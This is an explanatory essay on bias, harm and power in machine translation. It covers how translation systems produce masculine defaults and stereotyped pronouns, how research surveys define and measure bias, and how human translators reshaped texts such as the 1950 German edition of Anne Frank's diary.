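# Bias and power in machine translation

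## What machine translation does, and what bias, harm and power mean

Machine translation (MT) is the use of software to translate text from one language (the source language) into another (the target language). The software may be a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general-purpose large language model such as ChatGPT. For more than a decade, researchers have studied how MT affects people, including whether a system translates references to women as references to men, serves some languages far worse than others, or leaves particular users to correct its mistakes. Much of that discussion uses the words "bias", "harm" and "power", which different writers use in different ways.

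Google reports in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) that more than 1 billion people ask it for translation help each month, and that they translate around 1 trillion words, roughly a thousand words each. The service covers almost 250 languages. These figures exclude chatbots and competitors such as DeepL and Microsoft. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that about 4.5% of the ChatGPT messages they classified were for translation.

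### How the systems work

Google Translate began in 2006 as a statistical system. Such systems learned from parallel text, which is text paired with its human translation, by counting how often a phrase in one language lined up with a phrase in the other. They also counted how often words and short phrases occurred in the target language. To translate a sentence x, the classic version looked for the sentence y that maximized P(x|y) × P(y), with both factors estimated by counting what people had already written. The first factor measures how well y fits the source, and the second measures how natural y is in the target language.

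Neural systems, which Google adopted in 2016, replaced the separate counts with a single network. The network still learned from parallel text, but it took in the whole source sentence and produced the translation one word at a time. The probability of a full translation is a product of steps:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each word's probability depends on the source and on the words already written. Training adjusts the network until the human translations in its data get high probabilities. To turn these probabilities into a sentence, systems usually use beam search, which *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes. The system works from left to right, keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step, and ends with approximately the most probable full translation.

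Large language models also write word by word, but they learn differently. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) explain in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* that the training text is mostly monolingual, sometimes in a mixture of many languages. Developers then tune the model to follow instructions, and "translate this" becomes one instruction among many. Google now uses its Gemini models in Translate. A model trained this way can produce good sentences in a language for which it has seen little parallel text, but the content may come from text in other languages. In *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2024) imagine asking such a model, in a setting dominated by English data, to describe a typical breakfast in Urdu. The model might describe bacon and eggs in good Urdu.

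Some recent systems consider more than the single likeliest translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a translation competition in which a model generated a pool of candidate translations and language models voted between them, two at a time. General quality is now high enough that the best systems have mostly "solved" one earlier benchmark, according to *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a commercial translation model. The next few pages discuss a different kind of difficulty, which better fluency does not remove.

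### What the source leaves out

Languages differ in what their grammar requires speakers to state. In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages into three groups by how they mark the gender of people. Finnish and Turkish are genderless, marking it only in a few words such as "sister" and "brother". English marks it mainly in pronouns. Spanish and Arabic mark it across nouns, articles and adjectives. The Turkish *O iyi bir arkadaş* can mean "he is a good friend" or "she is a good friend", but a Spanish translation has to choose a gender and mark it several times.

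Sometimes the missing fact is in a nearby sentence. Google Research's *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation* (2021) gives a Spanish passage about Marie Curie in which the second sentence has no subject, as Spanish allows. English needs a pronoun there, and the first sentence shows which one, but older neural systems translated each sentence separately and could not use that information. Other texts don't contain the missing fact at all. Daphne du Maurier never reveals whether the cook in her novel *Rebecca* is a man or a woman, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to choose one.

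The best-known machine example is Finnish. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate this text on 20 February 2025:

> Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja.

*Hän* is the Finnish pronoun for a person of any gender, *on* means "is", *lääkäri* means "doctor" and *sairaanhoitaja* means "nurse". Both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." English would also have allowed "she" and then "he", the same pronoun twice, or "they". The translation specifies genders that the Finnish does not. Less obviously, it also implies that there are two people. The Finnish could describe one person with both jobs, but an English reader is unlikely to read "he" and "she" as the same person.

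Google already knew about this problem in 2018, when it began to show both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish *o bir doktor*. Johnson (2020) extended the feature to Finnish in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, using a second model that rewrites a gendered translation with the other pronoun. The rewriter worked only on single sentences, and Johnson left longer documents for later. That may be why two short sentences typed together still came out as one "he" and one "she" five years later.

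### How a tendency becomes a rule

Suppose 70% of the pronouns for doctors in the English training text are "he". A well-trained model will give "he" a probability of about 0.7 when the source doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. If the system outputs the most likely word, it will write "he" every time in such cases. A 51% majority in the data would have the same result as a 99% majority. For "nurse", "she" is the more common pronoun, so the system always writes "she".

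In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in German-to-English translation. They compared beam search with sampling, in which the system draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. For a fair comparison, they held overall quality equal, as measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation (a human translation treated as the correct answer). Where the reference had "she", sampling produced it too 35% of the time, and beam search 4%. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with masculine pronouns more often than sampling did, and never made the opposite swap.

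Roberts and colleagues equalised the scores by stopping the beam-search model's training after a third of one pass through the data, which weakens the comparison because a barely trained model might overuse common words even without beam search. But in their fully trained models, search also pushed the share of pronouns towards the more common gender. From English into German, that was the feminine, because *sie* can mean "she", "they" or "you" and so appears more often than *er*, "he". Search therefore favours frequent words, whatever their gender.

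Sampling would not fix the Finnish example either. It would sometimes produce "she is a doctor", but the pronoun would still be a guess, and the reader would have no way of knowing that it was.

Because men are frequent in most training text, translation systems tend to use masculine forms when the source gives no gender, a tendency called the masculine default. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew attention to it in 2014, after a commercial system translated an interview with her and referred to her as "he". It persists in language models. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, replaced "he" or "she" with "they" in English sentences about people at work and had five open models translate them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Between 69% and 93% of the gendered forms in the translations were masculine, depending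 on the model and language. *ConGA* (2026), which tested two models on English texts about people of unstated gender, also found far more masculine than feminine choices.

A masculine default differs from a stereotype, although the two often give the same output. Either could produce "He is a doctor", but a masculine default cannot produce "She is a nurse", so an association between nursing and women must have outweighed it. Such associations can even override the source. In July 2026 ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* in its Italian translation of an English sentence that referred to a housekeeper as "he".

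Spanish and French conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, and a careful human translator might do the same. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, attributes the masculine default partly to this convention, but finds that systems exaggerate it because masculine forms are also more common in their training data. Grammar justifies the default to some extent in Spanish, but much less in English, where "they" was available for both the doctor and the nurse.

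### What people mean by "bias"

In statistics, and in much AI research, bias is a deviation from an expected value, so whether an output is biased depends on which value is expected. For the pronoun beside "doctor", the expected value could be an even split, the share of women among doctors, or the share of "she" in the training text, and the same output can match one of these and differ from the others. Johnson's definition at Google avoids this choice by counting as bias any gender in the translation that the source did not specify. A system that adds gender this way in 90% of cases and later in 45% has halved its bias. When the source gives no gender, "she is a doctor" is as biased by this measure as "he is a doctor", and a system that used each pronoun half the time would score no better than one that always used "he".

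Bias can also mean a leaning, a tendency to choose one option when nothing requires it. A leaning can be observed even when there is no right answer. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, introduced the term "prior bias" for a model's default gender when the source has no cue, and they point out that this default is not a matter of correctness. People have leanings too. When a translator of *Rebecca* made the cook male or female, nothing in the book determined the choice.

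The computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave bias a stronger meaning in 1996, when they called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues adopt this definition for MT. A system that always writes "colour" and never "color" leans systematically, but it would be odd to call that unfair. Showing unfairness requires saying who loses, what they lose and why they should not have to. Counting pronouns cannot settle this. For that reason, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a survey of research on bias in language technology, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) call the analysis of bias "inherently normative", meaning that it rests on a judgement about which behaviour is good and which is harmful.

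People sometimes also call plain mistakes bias. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, relays a case that the medical translator Carol Bereuter described to the BBC. An AI translation had turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. That could kill someone, so it is worse than a wrong pronoun by almost any measure. But it threatens any patient who gets the leaflet, whatever their gender, so it is not unfair in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. More evidence could change that classification. If such mistakes were much more common in Somali leaflets than in French ones, Somali speakers would be getting a worse service, and that difference would need a justification in a way that a single mistake does not.

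### Two kinds of harm

Most writers on the subject divide harms into two kinds, as Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues proposed in 2017. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities between social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group unfavourably, stereotypes it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

The Finnish example is of the second kind. The translation repeats the idea that doctors are men and nurses are women, even if no reader acts on it. It also leaves out people who are neither men nor women, whom *hän* includes.

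Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues illustrate allocational harm with a woman who runs her own biography through an MT system. The system writes about her in the masculine, so she has to spend time correcting it, while a man with the same career does not. They reason that a translation service is itself a resource, so if it works better for some groups than others, that resource is shared unequally. Blodgett and colleagues instead classify differences in system performance as representational harm, and keep the allocational label for things such as credit and jobs. Anyone who counts studies of "allocational harm" will therefore get different totals depending on which scheme they follow.

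### Ideology and power

An ideology is a set of beliefs about how society is or should be ordered, and those who hold it often take it for granted. A language ideology is a set of beliefs about which languages or ways of speaking are correct, prestigious or normal. The Real Academia Española, the body that issues official guidance on Spanish, has rejected new non-binary forms and defended the masculine as a form that covers everybody. Other Spanish speakers think this usage makes women invisible. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a translation system that defaults to the masculine is following the rules or taking a side.

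MT is also sociotechnical, meaning that its effects come from the technology together with the people and institutions that build it, use it and are subject to it. For example, Google's 2018 change affected users partly through the company's decision about what to display. Users who would have seen only "he is a doctor", with a gender the source had not specified, could now see both the masculine and feminine versions and choose between them.

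Power in machine translation is the ability to decide which translations exist, which ones count as correct, and who is harmed by mistakes. The idea comes partly from the study of language. Blodgett and colleagues cite the anthropologist Jane Hill on struggles over "the right to decide what words will mean", in a case where white Americans insisted on place names that Indigenous speakers found offensive.

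A few companies hold much of the first ability. Moorkens and colleagues note that Microsoft's Bing Translator offers Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, but lacks languages with huge numbers of speakers. They add that the companies could withdraw their free services or start charging for them. Coverage has widened much since, and Yao puts Google Translate's at 95% of the world's population. The remaining 5% is about 400 million people, and even supported languages may be translated badly.

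Whoever sets the standard has the second ability. This may be a language academy or the engineers who choose the reference translations used to score a system.

The consequences of mistakes are harder to see because they depend on who is reading. Colliander reports on a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI. In a study of 119 articles, its translators changed 27% of the machine's text before publication, and three in four corrections repaired errors that the AI had introduced. These translators knew both languages and spent working hours fixing the mistakes. People who use MT because they cannot read the source have no way to check the translation against it, and Bereuter thinks their position is getting worse because the text now sounds so natural that errors are much harder to spot.

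## Surveys of the research: what studies of bias measure and leave out

Researchers have written hundreds of papers on bias in language technology. A survey of these papers can show what researchers know about harm by recording what each paper measured. Blodgett and colleagues did this in 2020 for natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. Two later surveys, one of machine translation and one of AI in general, give some idea of whether the research changed. Because such surveys cover only what researchers studied, they can't show how much harm translation systems do, and a harm that no paper mentions could still be common.

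### How Blodgett and colleagues sorted 146 papers

"Language (Technology) is Power" searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for "bias" and "fairness" in papers available before May 2020. It excluded papers about unrelated kinds of bias, such as the assumptions a learning algorithm needs in order to generalise, and papers that used NLP to study prejudice in society rather than in a system. It also excluded research on speech. The survey then followed citations to and from the papers it had kept. A check of the leading conferences in neighbouring fields found no further papers. Of the 146 papers in the final set, 54 were about embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a system, and only 8 were about machine translation.

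For each paper, they recorded the problem its authors gave as the reason for the work (the motivation) and what those authors measured or tried to reduce (the technique).

| What the paper was about | Papers with this motivation | Papers with this technique |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harm of any other kind | 52 | 43 |
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
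| Vague, or no reason given | 23 | 0 |
| Survey or framework papers | 20 | 20 |

A "questionable correlation" is a link between a system's behaviour and language typical of some group, such as a different emotion score for sentences that contain certain names. The columns add up to more than 146 because some papers are counted in more than one row.

Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, and four measured it or tried to reduce it. The full lists at the back of the survey show that only two of those four are among the thirty, and the other two had vague motivations or none. So 28 of the 30 papers neither measured allocational harm nor tried to reduce it.

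About 16% of the papers paired a stereotype inside a system, which is a representational harm, with an allocational harm it might cause later, usually to job applicants whose CVs a machine was sorting. Sometimes the hypothetical later harm involved translation. Brunet and colleagues wrote in 2019 that using embeddings in "automated translation systems or as hiring aids" risked "perpetuating problematic biases", but didn't explain what those biases would do, or to whom.

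Another 16%, the 23 papers in the "vague" row, had no clear motivation. Blodgett and colleagues left ten more papers out of that row because they were written for a competition on ambiguous pronouns, where nobody expects much discussion of harm. Including them would raise the share to about 23%.

They also report that 32% of the papers showed no normative reasoning, meaning the papers made no claim that anything was wrong beyond poor performance. In one of their translation examples, Saunders and Byrne wrote in 2020 that "translations are better for sentences involving men", which describes a pattern of errors without saying that it wrongs anyone. However, 32% equals 47 of the 146 papers, the same number as in the "questionable correlations" row, and ten of the papers in that row also cite allocational harms. If the two groups are the same, it would be safer to say that 32% of the papers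 gave at least one motivation with no normative reasoning.

The sorting depended on the judgement of four people, and a single sentence could move a paper from one row to another. They say, for example, that they would have called a paper on chatbots vague based on its main statement of purpose, but a sentence elsewhere in it changed their minds. They published every classification, so anyone who disagrees can recount, though no plausible amount of reclassifying would close a gap of 30 to 4.

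### Two meanings of "bias" in translation research

Blodgett and colleagues use two of the eight translation papers to show that researchers working on the same task can mean different things by "bias".

Cho and colleagues (2019) studied source texts with gender-neutral pronouns, like the Finnish *hän*. They worried that a system learns to connect a neutral pronoun with "he" or "she" because of the words around it, and so adds a social assumption that the source doesn't contain. They thought this might offend users who expected a fairer representation. Blodgett and colleagues classed the paper's motivation as partly representational harm and partly questionable correlation, and its technique as questionable correlation alone.

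In the same year, Stanovsky and colleagues used English sentences meant to make a person's gender clear and checked whether translations into other languages kept it. They considered a system biased if it relied on a stereotype when the sentence itself indicated the gender. They also compared how well systems did for different groups, so Blodgett and colleagues classed the technique under stereotyping, other representational harms and questionable correlations.

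A system that always follows the gender in the source when there is one, and writes "he" when there isn't, would get a perfect score on the kind of test Stanovsky and colleagues used. It would also add a gender to every neutral pronoun, which is what worried Cho and colleagues. Someone who read only that the system had "low gender bias" would not know which result to expect. Both behaviors are worth measuring, but progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other.

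### The argument behind the counts

The numbers are part of a longer argument. Blodgett and colleagues don't set it out as a list, but it goes roughly like this:

1. To call a system's behaviour "bias" is to judge that the behaviour is bad.
2. That judgement is incomplete until someone says which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.
3. Most papers leave some of this out, and many measure something other than the harm they name.
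4. To answer these questions, researchers need to know how language helps to keep some social groups above others, which linguists, anthropologists and social psychologists have studied for decades.
5. Most NLP papers make little use of that work.
6. NLP researchers therefore risk measuring "only what is convenient to measure" and missing what matters more.

The table supports the claim about mismatched measurements well. The claim that NLP researchers neglect other fields has weaker support, because Blodgett and colleagues give an overall impression rather than a count. They also name exceptions, such as a well-known test for stereotypes in embeddings that copies the design of the Implicit Association Test from social psychology.

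The fourth step, from beliefs about a way of speaking to beliefs about the people who speak that way, matters most. If it holds, a system that treats some language as inferior harms its speakers even if nobody can point to a lost job, and a paper doesn't need to imagine a CV filter to show that representational harm matters. For gender in translation, some of the outside research already exists. Savoldi and colleagues' 2025 review of translation research cites studies in which masculine job titles reinforced stereotyped beliefs about who does a job and affected how well women in those jobs succeeded. A paper on masculine defaults could cite such findings instead of a general worry about "social injustice".

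### What they recommend

Blodgett and colleagues make three recommendations. First, researchers should base their work on what other fields know about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Second, they should state openly why a behaviour is harmful, in what ways and to whom. Third, they should study how the people affected by a system live and use language, and question the balance of power between those people and the developers.

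The last recommendation goes beyond better measurement. Blodgett and colleagues object that researchers who rely on the usual remedies, such as collecting new data or training a better model, take for granted that the system should exist and leave every decision with the people who build it. They want researchers to ask whether a community resists a system, what people lose when the system works badly for them, and whether "good" language has come to mean language that existing systems handle easily. These questions are hard to answer with a test set, and in most cases someone would have to talk to people.

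Their worked example is African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken mainly by Black people in the United States. Four papers had found that software for identifying languages or analysing grammar worked less well on text with features of AAE. Two more had found that systems for detecting offensive posts rated tweets with those features as more offensive. The first four papers reported only the difference in performance. The other two also explained that the ratings could make people think worse of AAE, lead platforms to remove more of its speakers' posts, and push those speakers to change how they write.

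Blodgett and colleagues think even the two fuller papers left out the important history of how Americans have treated AAE. Many people still regard it as bad English. Its speakers have been treated worse because of this in schools, when looking for housing, and in court, where people have misunderstood or disbelieved their testimony. An offensive-language filter that penalises AAE repeats a judgement that already does its speakers great harm. This history makes an error on AAE more serious than an equally large error on, say, legal English, which an engineer might treat as just another difficult kind of text. The same reasoning would apply to a system that translates a stigmatised dialect poorly.

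They also retell a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. The team was adding Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and the employee asked about African-American English (AAE). The boss replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". This is a single second-hand anecdote, but if it's accurate, the decision that hurt AAE speakers was made before there was any output to test.

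The case study shows how to reason about a harm, but it doesn't include a new test or a system improved by following its advice. It ends with the claim that technical remedies will "necessarily be incomplete" unless they also dismantle racial hierarchies. It is easy to accept that the remedies are incomplete, but the case study gives little idea of what it would mean for a measurement technique to dismantle a hierarchy.

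### The bias statement

The most concrete response came in the same year, 2020, when the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP) required every paper to include a "bias statement" explaining the harm its authors had in mind. The workshop also gave each paper one reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who paid particular attention to that statement.

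In *How to Write a Bias Statement* (2021), Hardmeier, Costa-jussà, Blodgett and colleagues explain what they were looking for in such statements. Their example of a bad one is that biased embeddings "can lead to biased downstream systems and contribute to social injustice". A better one is that software for working out whom a pronoun refers to is harmful if it treats gender as fixed and binary, because it erases or excludes non-binary and transgender people. The better statement identifies a behaviour, a group and a reason, so a reader can disagree with any of the three.

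The guide also includes, as a model answer, a full statement from a paper on embeddings. The paper says that linking jobs to one gender spreads stereotypes about what men and women can do, and that systems should counteract existing inequalities rather than reinforce them. The statement is admirably frank, but it also cites the pay gap in science and engineering, which a study of embeddings cannot measure. This is a small example of the habit that Blodgett and colleagues had criticised, citing a distant allocational harm while measuring something else.

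Hardmeier and colleagues report that several authors found the reviewers' suggestions useful, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the bias statements changed what authors measured. GeBNLP (2025), in its call for papers, *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, still required authors to define which behaviours they counted as bias and why those were harmful, in what ways and to whom. Basta (2026), announcing the next edition in *Call for Papers*, encouraged authors to go beyond binary gender but didn't mention a bias statement, which may have appeared only in the fuller rules.

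The *Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP)* is also small, with 118 papers listed on the archive's page for its five editions from 2020 to 2025. In *Practising responsibility*, Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025) count bias statements among NLP's established ethics policies, along with a code of ethics and ethical reviews. But most people who publish on bias do so outside this workshop.

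### Did practice change?

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that papers still tended to use narrow definitions that covered only one of the many ways gender bias appears in language. It was too early to expect much, and two surveys from 2025 are more useful.

Savoldi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology in December 2024 for papers on gender or bias in machine translation. Of 308 results, 133 were relevant, the earliest from 2016. Two of the team divided the papers and discussed borderline cases. Of the relevant papers, 108 were explicitly about gender bias. In 58 of these, the researchers discussed possible harm to disadvantaged groups, and in the other 50, or 46%, they treated bias as a problem of data or of differences between languages. Very few drew on the wider literature on gender, language and inequality, and Savoldi and colleagues saw no steady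 rise in attention to the social side over the years.

The other survey, *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), examined 189 papers on bias in AI from the previous ten years. It reports that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition of bias. Sixty-one of these, including the translation paper by Saunders and Byrne that Blodgett and colleagues had quoted, offered only examples. The other 94 treated bias only as a formula or a score. The remaining 34 papers defined bias in words.

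The label "no working definition" therefore includes papers that defined bias only mathematically. One group of researchers, for example, defined gender bias in image search as the difference between the numbers of pictures of each gender, adjusted for scale. Most people would call that a definition, although it doesn't explain why the difference matters. A fairer summary might be that a third of the papers had no definition, half had only a mathematical one, and the remaining 18% explained the idea in words.

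The two surveys used different tests, so the 46% and the 82% don't show that translation researchers are more careful than other AI researchers. A paper with a mathematical definition and a paragraph about harm to women would pass Savoldi and colleagues' test but fail Ghosh and Wilson's. The opposite can happen too. Ghosh and Wilson accepted a definition that sorts the biases of automatic evaluators by whether they depend on the meaning of a text, which has nothing to do with who is harmed.

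The samples differ as well. Ghosh and Wilson required papers to include a term such as "AI" or "large language model" along with "bias", "harm" or "stereotype", which would miss many translation papers. For two large conferences, they screened only the first 250 Google Scholar results from each. Their 82% figure describes the 189 papers in their sample and shouldn't be generalized to AI research as a whole.

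Their figures for recent work are also inconsistent. The abstract says that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition came out in the past five years, but the introduction says "74 of these 136". This contradiction appears in both the preprint and the published version. No other total in the paper matches 136, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The paper also gives 94 as the number of papers with only a mathematical definition, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

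Roughly seven in ten recent papers, at least, did not define bias in words. Only 34 papers in the whole sample did. Even if all 34 were recent, the share of recent papers without a definition would be 73% (94 out of 128), or 69% if the count was 74 instead of 94. But these figures don't show whether things got better or worse. Using the abstract's count of 94, the rate could have fallen from 100% in the earlier papers to 73%, or risen from 64% to 100%, depending on when those 34 papers appeared. "Recent" also includes papers, such as the one by Saunders and Byrne, that came out too early to follow the 2020 advice.

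People seem to have cited the survey much more than they followed it. Ghosh and Wilson counted over 1,400 citations in less than five years. In their own sample, they found three papers that defined bias with explicit reference to what Blodgett and colleagues had asked for. Most of the others that cited the survey used it for its definitions of allocational and representational harm.

### What translation studies leave out

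The review by Savoldi and colleagues covers only gender, as does most research on bias in machine translation. Ghosh and Wilson quote Huang and Xiong, who wrote in 2024 that this research had "almost exclusively focused" on gender.

Even the research on gender bias is narrow. Of the 133 papers, 118 worked with single sentences, so their systems could not use clues from the previous sentence. English to German appeared in 58 papers, while each language pair outside the 25 most common appeared only once or twice. Gender was binary in 105 papers, and only five looked at gender together with another characteristic, such as race or sexual orientation.

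Savoldi and colleagues ran a small test to show what studies can miss because of that last omission. In August 2024 they had four systems translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. The girl's partner was a man in all 12 translations, and the boy's was a man in 10. A study that counted only gender would record a strong masculine default but miss that the girl never had a girlfriend, while the boy usually had a boyfriend. The boy's result was probably due to the masculine default being stronger than the assumption that couples are a man and a woman. Two sentence patterns are too few to show how common this is.

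The most serious omission is people, whose judgement was used to measure bias in only 40 of the 133 papers. In 27 of these, they mostly checked translations, often as language experts. Researchers asked potentially affected users about their experiences or preferences in another 12, all about non-binary language. In the remaining paper, a community took part in the research itself. So after nearly a decade, studies of bias against women in translation software had hardly included the women who use it, although one recent experiment measured the extra work of correcting translations into the feminine.

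Fifty-one papers proposed ways to reduce bias. When Schiebinger raised the masculine default with Google and other language-processing experts at a workshop, they listened for about 20 minutes and then said, "We can fix that!" A decade later, Savoldi and colleagues found many fixes but none that was clearly best. The proposals addressed different problems, and researchers tested them on different benchmarks and in few languages, so it is hard to tell what each one does best.

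### Objections to the critique

A practical researcher might reply that narrow technical work does a lot of good without social theory. Google's 2018 decision to show both pronouns helped users, and its engineers only needed to define bias simply as gender that the translation adds. Blodgett and colleagues concede part of this. They say earlier papers "laid vital groundwork" and call the studies of AAE critical for showing where systems fail.

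But a definition also limits what a fix covers. Showing two versions still leaves out people who are neither men nor women. It also becomes unwieldy when a sentence mentions several people. Savoldi and colleagues cite work in which realistic sentences needed more than ten alternatives. The objection is convincing when everyone agrees on the right answer, as when a system calls a woman "he" after the source has called her "she", but it is weaker when the source leaves the choice open, because somebody must then decide which outcomes are acceptable.

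Others may object that the critique brings politics into what should be measurement. It does have political commitments, since it asks researchers to "reimagine the power relations" between developers and communities. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) go further in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*. They trace bias in language systems to 500 years of racism, sexism and homophobia, and argue that the only way to fix it is to address those social problems, with social scientists helping to reduce bias in the models. They dismiss much existing work as cosmetic. Calling this the only way seems too strong, given that Google's change helped some users while society stayed much the same.

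The usual reply is that measurement already involves value judgements, and it's better to state them openly. This is a good defence of asking researchers to say who is harmed and why. A supporter of the Real Academia Española, for example, could write a good bias statement explaining that the masculine form includes everyone and that a system using it harms no one, and readers could then argue with those reasons. The reply is a weaker defence of the other recommendations, which tell researchers what to read and whose experience to put first. Someone could reasonably accept the demand for clear statements and reject the rest, but would still have to explain why 28 papers named a harm that they did nothing to measure or reduce.

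It is also possible to define bias without judging anything. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) argues that biases are integral to AI systems and sometimes preferable to less biased alternatives. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a formula:

B = 1 / D(P(output | input) ‖ P(output))

P(output) is what the system tends to produce regardless of the input, P(output | input) is what it produces for a particular input, and D measures how far apart the two are. The less a system responds to its input, the higher its bias. If it ignores the input completely, D is zero and the bias is infinite.

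By this formula, a system that writes "he" for everyone in the Finnish example is infinitely biased in its choice of pronoun, because it ignores its input. A system that writes "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses uses the input, so its bias is lower, although most people would call its output more stereotyped. This odd result doesn't refute Resnik, who presents the formula as a first attempt and says that the real question is what people mean by "harmful". His argument that language models inevitably absorb harmful biases doesn't depend on a particular answer, but anyone deciding which of the two systems to fix first needs one.

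A result can be correct even if the paper never defines bias. Roberts and colleagues measured how much less often beam search produced "she" than sampling did, and the accuracy of their numbers doesn't depend on how bias is defined. The criticism from Blodgett and colleagues is compatible with this, because it applies to the inference from "this score fell" to "this system does less harm". That inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure, and nobody can check construct validity until the researchers define the concept.

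## Textual and historical studies: how human translators' views shape translations

Scholars were studying how translators' beliefs affect their translations decades before concerns arose about the pronouns in Google Translate. They usually compare a source text with its translation and look for shifts, which are places where the two differ in meaning, emphasis or tone. Shifts that the target language required are poor evidence of the translator's views, so the informative ones are those the translator could have avoided. For example, Spanish requires a translator of *Rebecca* to give the cook a gender, so the presence of a gender reveals nothing about the translator's views, though the choice of a man or a woman might.

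A scholar who finds several such shifts checks whether they slant the text in the same direction, then looks for reasons outside it, including who the translator was, who paid for the work, and what publishers could print at the time. Letters, drafts and interviews help. A second translation of the same source also helps because it shows what the target language allowed.

André Lefevere supplied much of the theory. In *Literature, Comparative and Translated* (1983), he described translation as one kind of "refraction", a text adapted from another to fit an ideology, a period's idea of good literature, or both. He also counted school anthologies, film versions and critical essays as refractions. In later work he called the process rewriting.

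In Lefevere's account, rewriters work under patrons, such as a king, a church or a political party. Patronage combines an ideology, an income and a social position. A court might control all three, while in a modern market they usually come from different sources. Patrons rarely enforce their views themselves, because teachers, critics and translators do it for them. Translators know about these pressures and can choose to comply, complain or rebel.

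### Anne Frank in German

One of Lefevere's own cases was the first German edition of Anne Frank's diary, published in 1950. The translator, Anneliese Schütz, was a Jewish journalist from Berlin who had fled to Amsterdam, taught literature to Anne's sister Margot, and survived the Theresienstadt camp. Sepp and Humblé (2025), in *Memória coletiva e tradução*, draw on Lefevere's analysis and compare her German with the Dutch edition of 1947. These are some of the shifts, put into English:

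| Dutch, 1947 | Schütz's German, 1950 |
|---|---|
| "Hitler's Jewish laws" | "Hitler's laws" |
| "Jewish law followed Jewish law" | "One dictatorial law followed the other" |
| "all civilised languages, so no German" (a rule for the hiding place) | "All civilised languages... but quietly!!!" |
| Students must declare that they "sympathise with the Germans" | Students must sign "a declaration of loyalty" |
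| No greater enmity in the world than "between Germans and Jews" | No greater enmity than "between these Germans and the Jews" |

Scholars argue most about the enmity sentence. Anne wrote *tussen Duitsers en Joden* ("between Germans and Jews"), which German can copy word for word as *zwischen Deutschen und Juden*. By adding "these", Schütz limited Anne's statement about Germans to some Germans.

In the passage that Sepp and Humblé print from the entry about the Jewish laws, the Dutch has sixteen words built on *Jood* ("Jew"), while the German has five. Anne starts sentence after sentence with the word: Jews must hand in their bicycles, Jews may not take the tram. Some of the difference could be stylistic, since a writer who disliked repetition would replace "Jews" with "they". But style doesn't explain why a "Jewish law" became a "dictatorial law", which might have applied to anyone.

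Sepp and Humblé also counted words across the whole book and compared Schütz's translation with Mirjam Pressler's new German translation from 1991. Words built on *Jud-* appear 75 times in Schütz and 96 times in Pressler, and words built on *deutsch-* appear 65 and 94 times. These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because Pressler's edition is longer, having restored material missing from the earlier one. Comparing the two translations also helps in assessing individual changes. Anne called her family *volbloed-Joden*, "full-blooded Jews", and Schütz dropped "full-blooded", which removed an echo of Nazi racial law. But Pressler, whom Sepp and Humblé generally find closer to the Dutch, dropped it too.

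This case is unusually strong because the people involved explained their reasons. Anne Frank House's *Anneliese Schütz*, a biographical page, records that Schütz added "these" in consultation with Otto Frank, Anne's father. In 1959 Schütz told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that a book to be sold in Germany should not contain insults to Germans. Otto Frank gave a different reason: Anne had not judged all Germans alike, and the family had had good German friends. The scholar Simone Schroth objects that the Dutch contains no such distinction, so the added word reverses the sense.

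Schütz therefore made the change deliberately, to suit what she thought German buyers would accept. She is unlikely to have wanted to protect the people who had deported her. Her motive fits the economic part of Lefevere's concept of patronage better than the ideological part.

She also made ordinary mistakes. She turned an idiom for "the whole crew" into "the whole rats' nest", and she translated *dropjes*, "liquorice", as *Tropfen*, "drops", an error that ideology isn't needed to explain.

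### Style, empire, silence and framing

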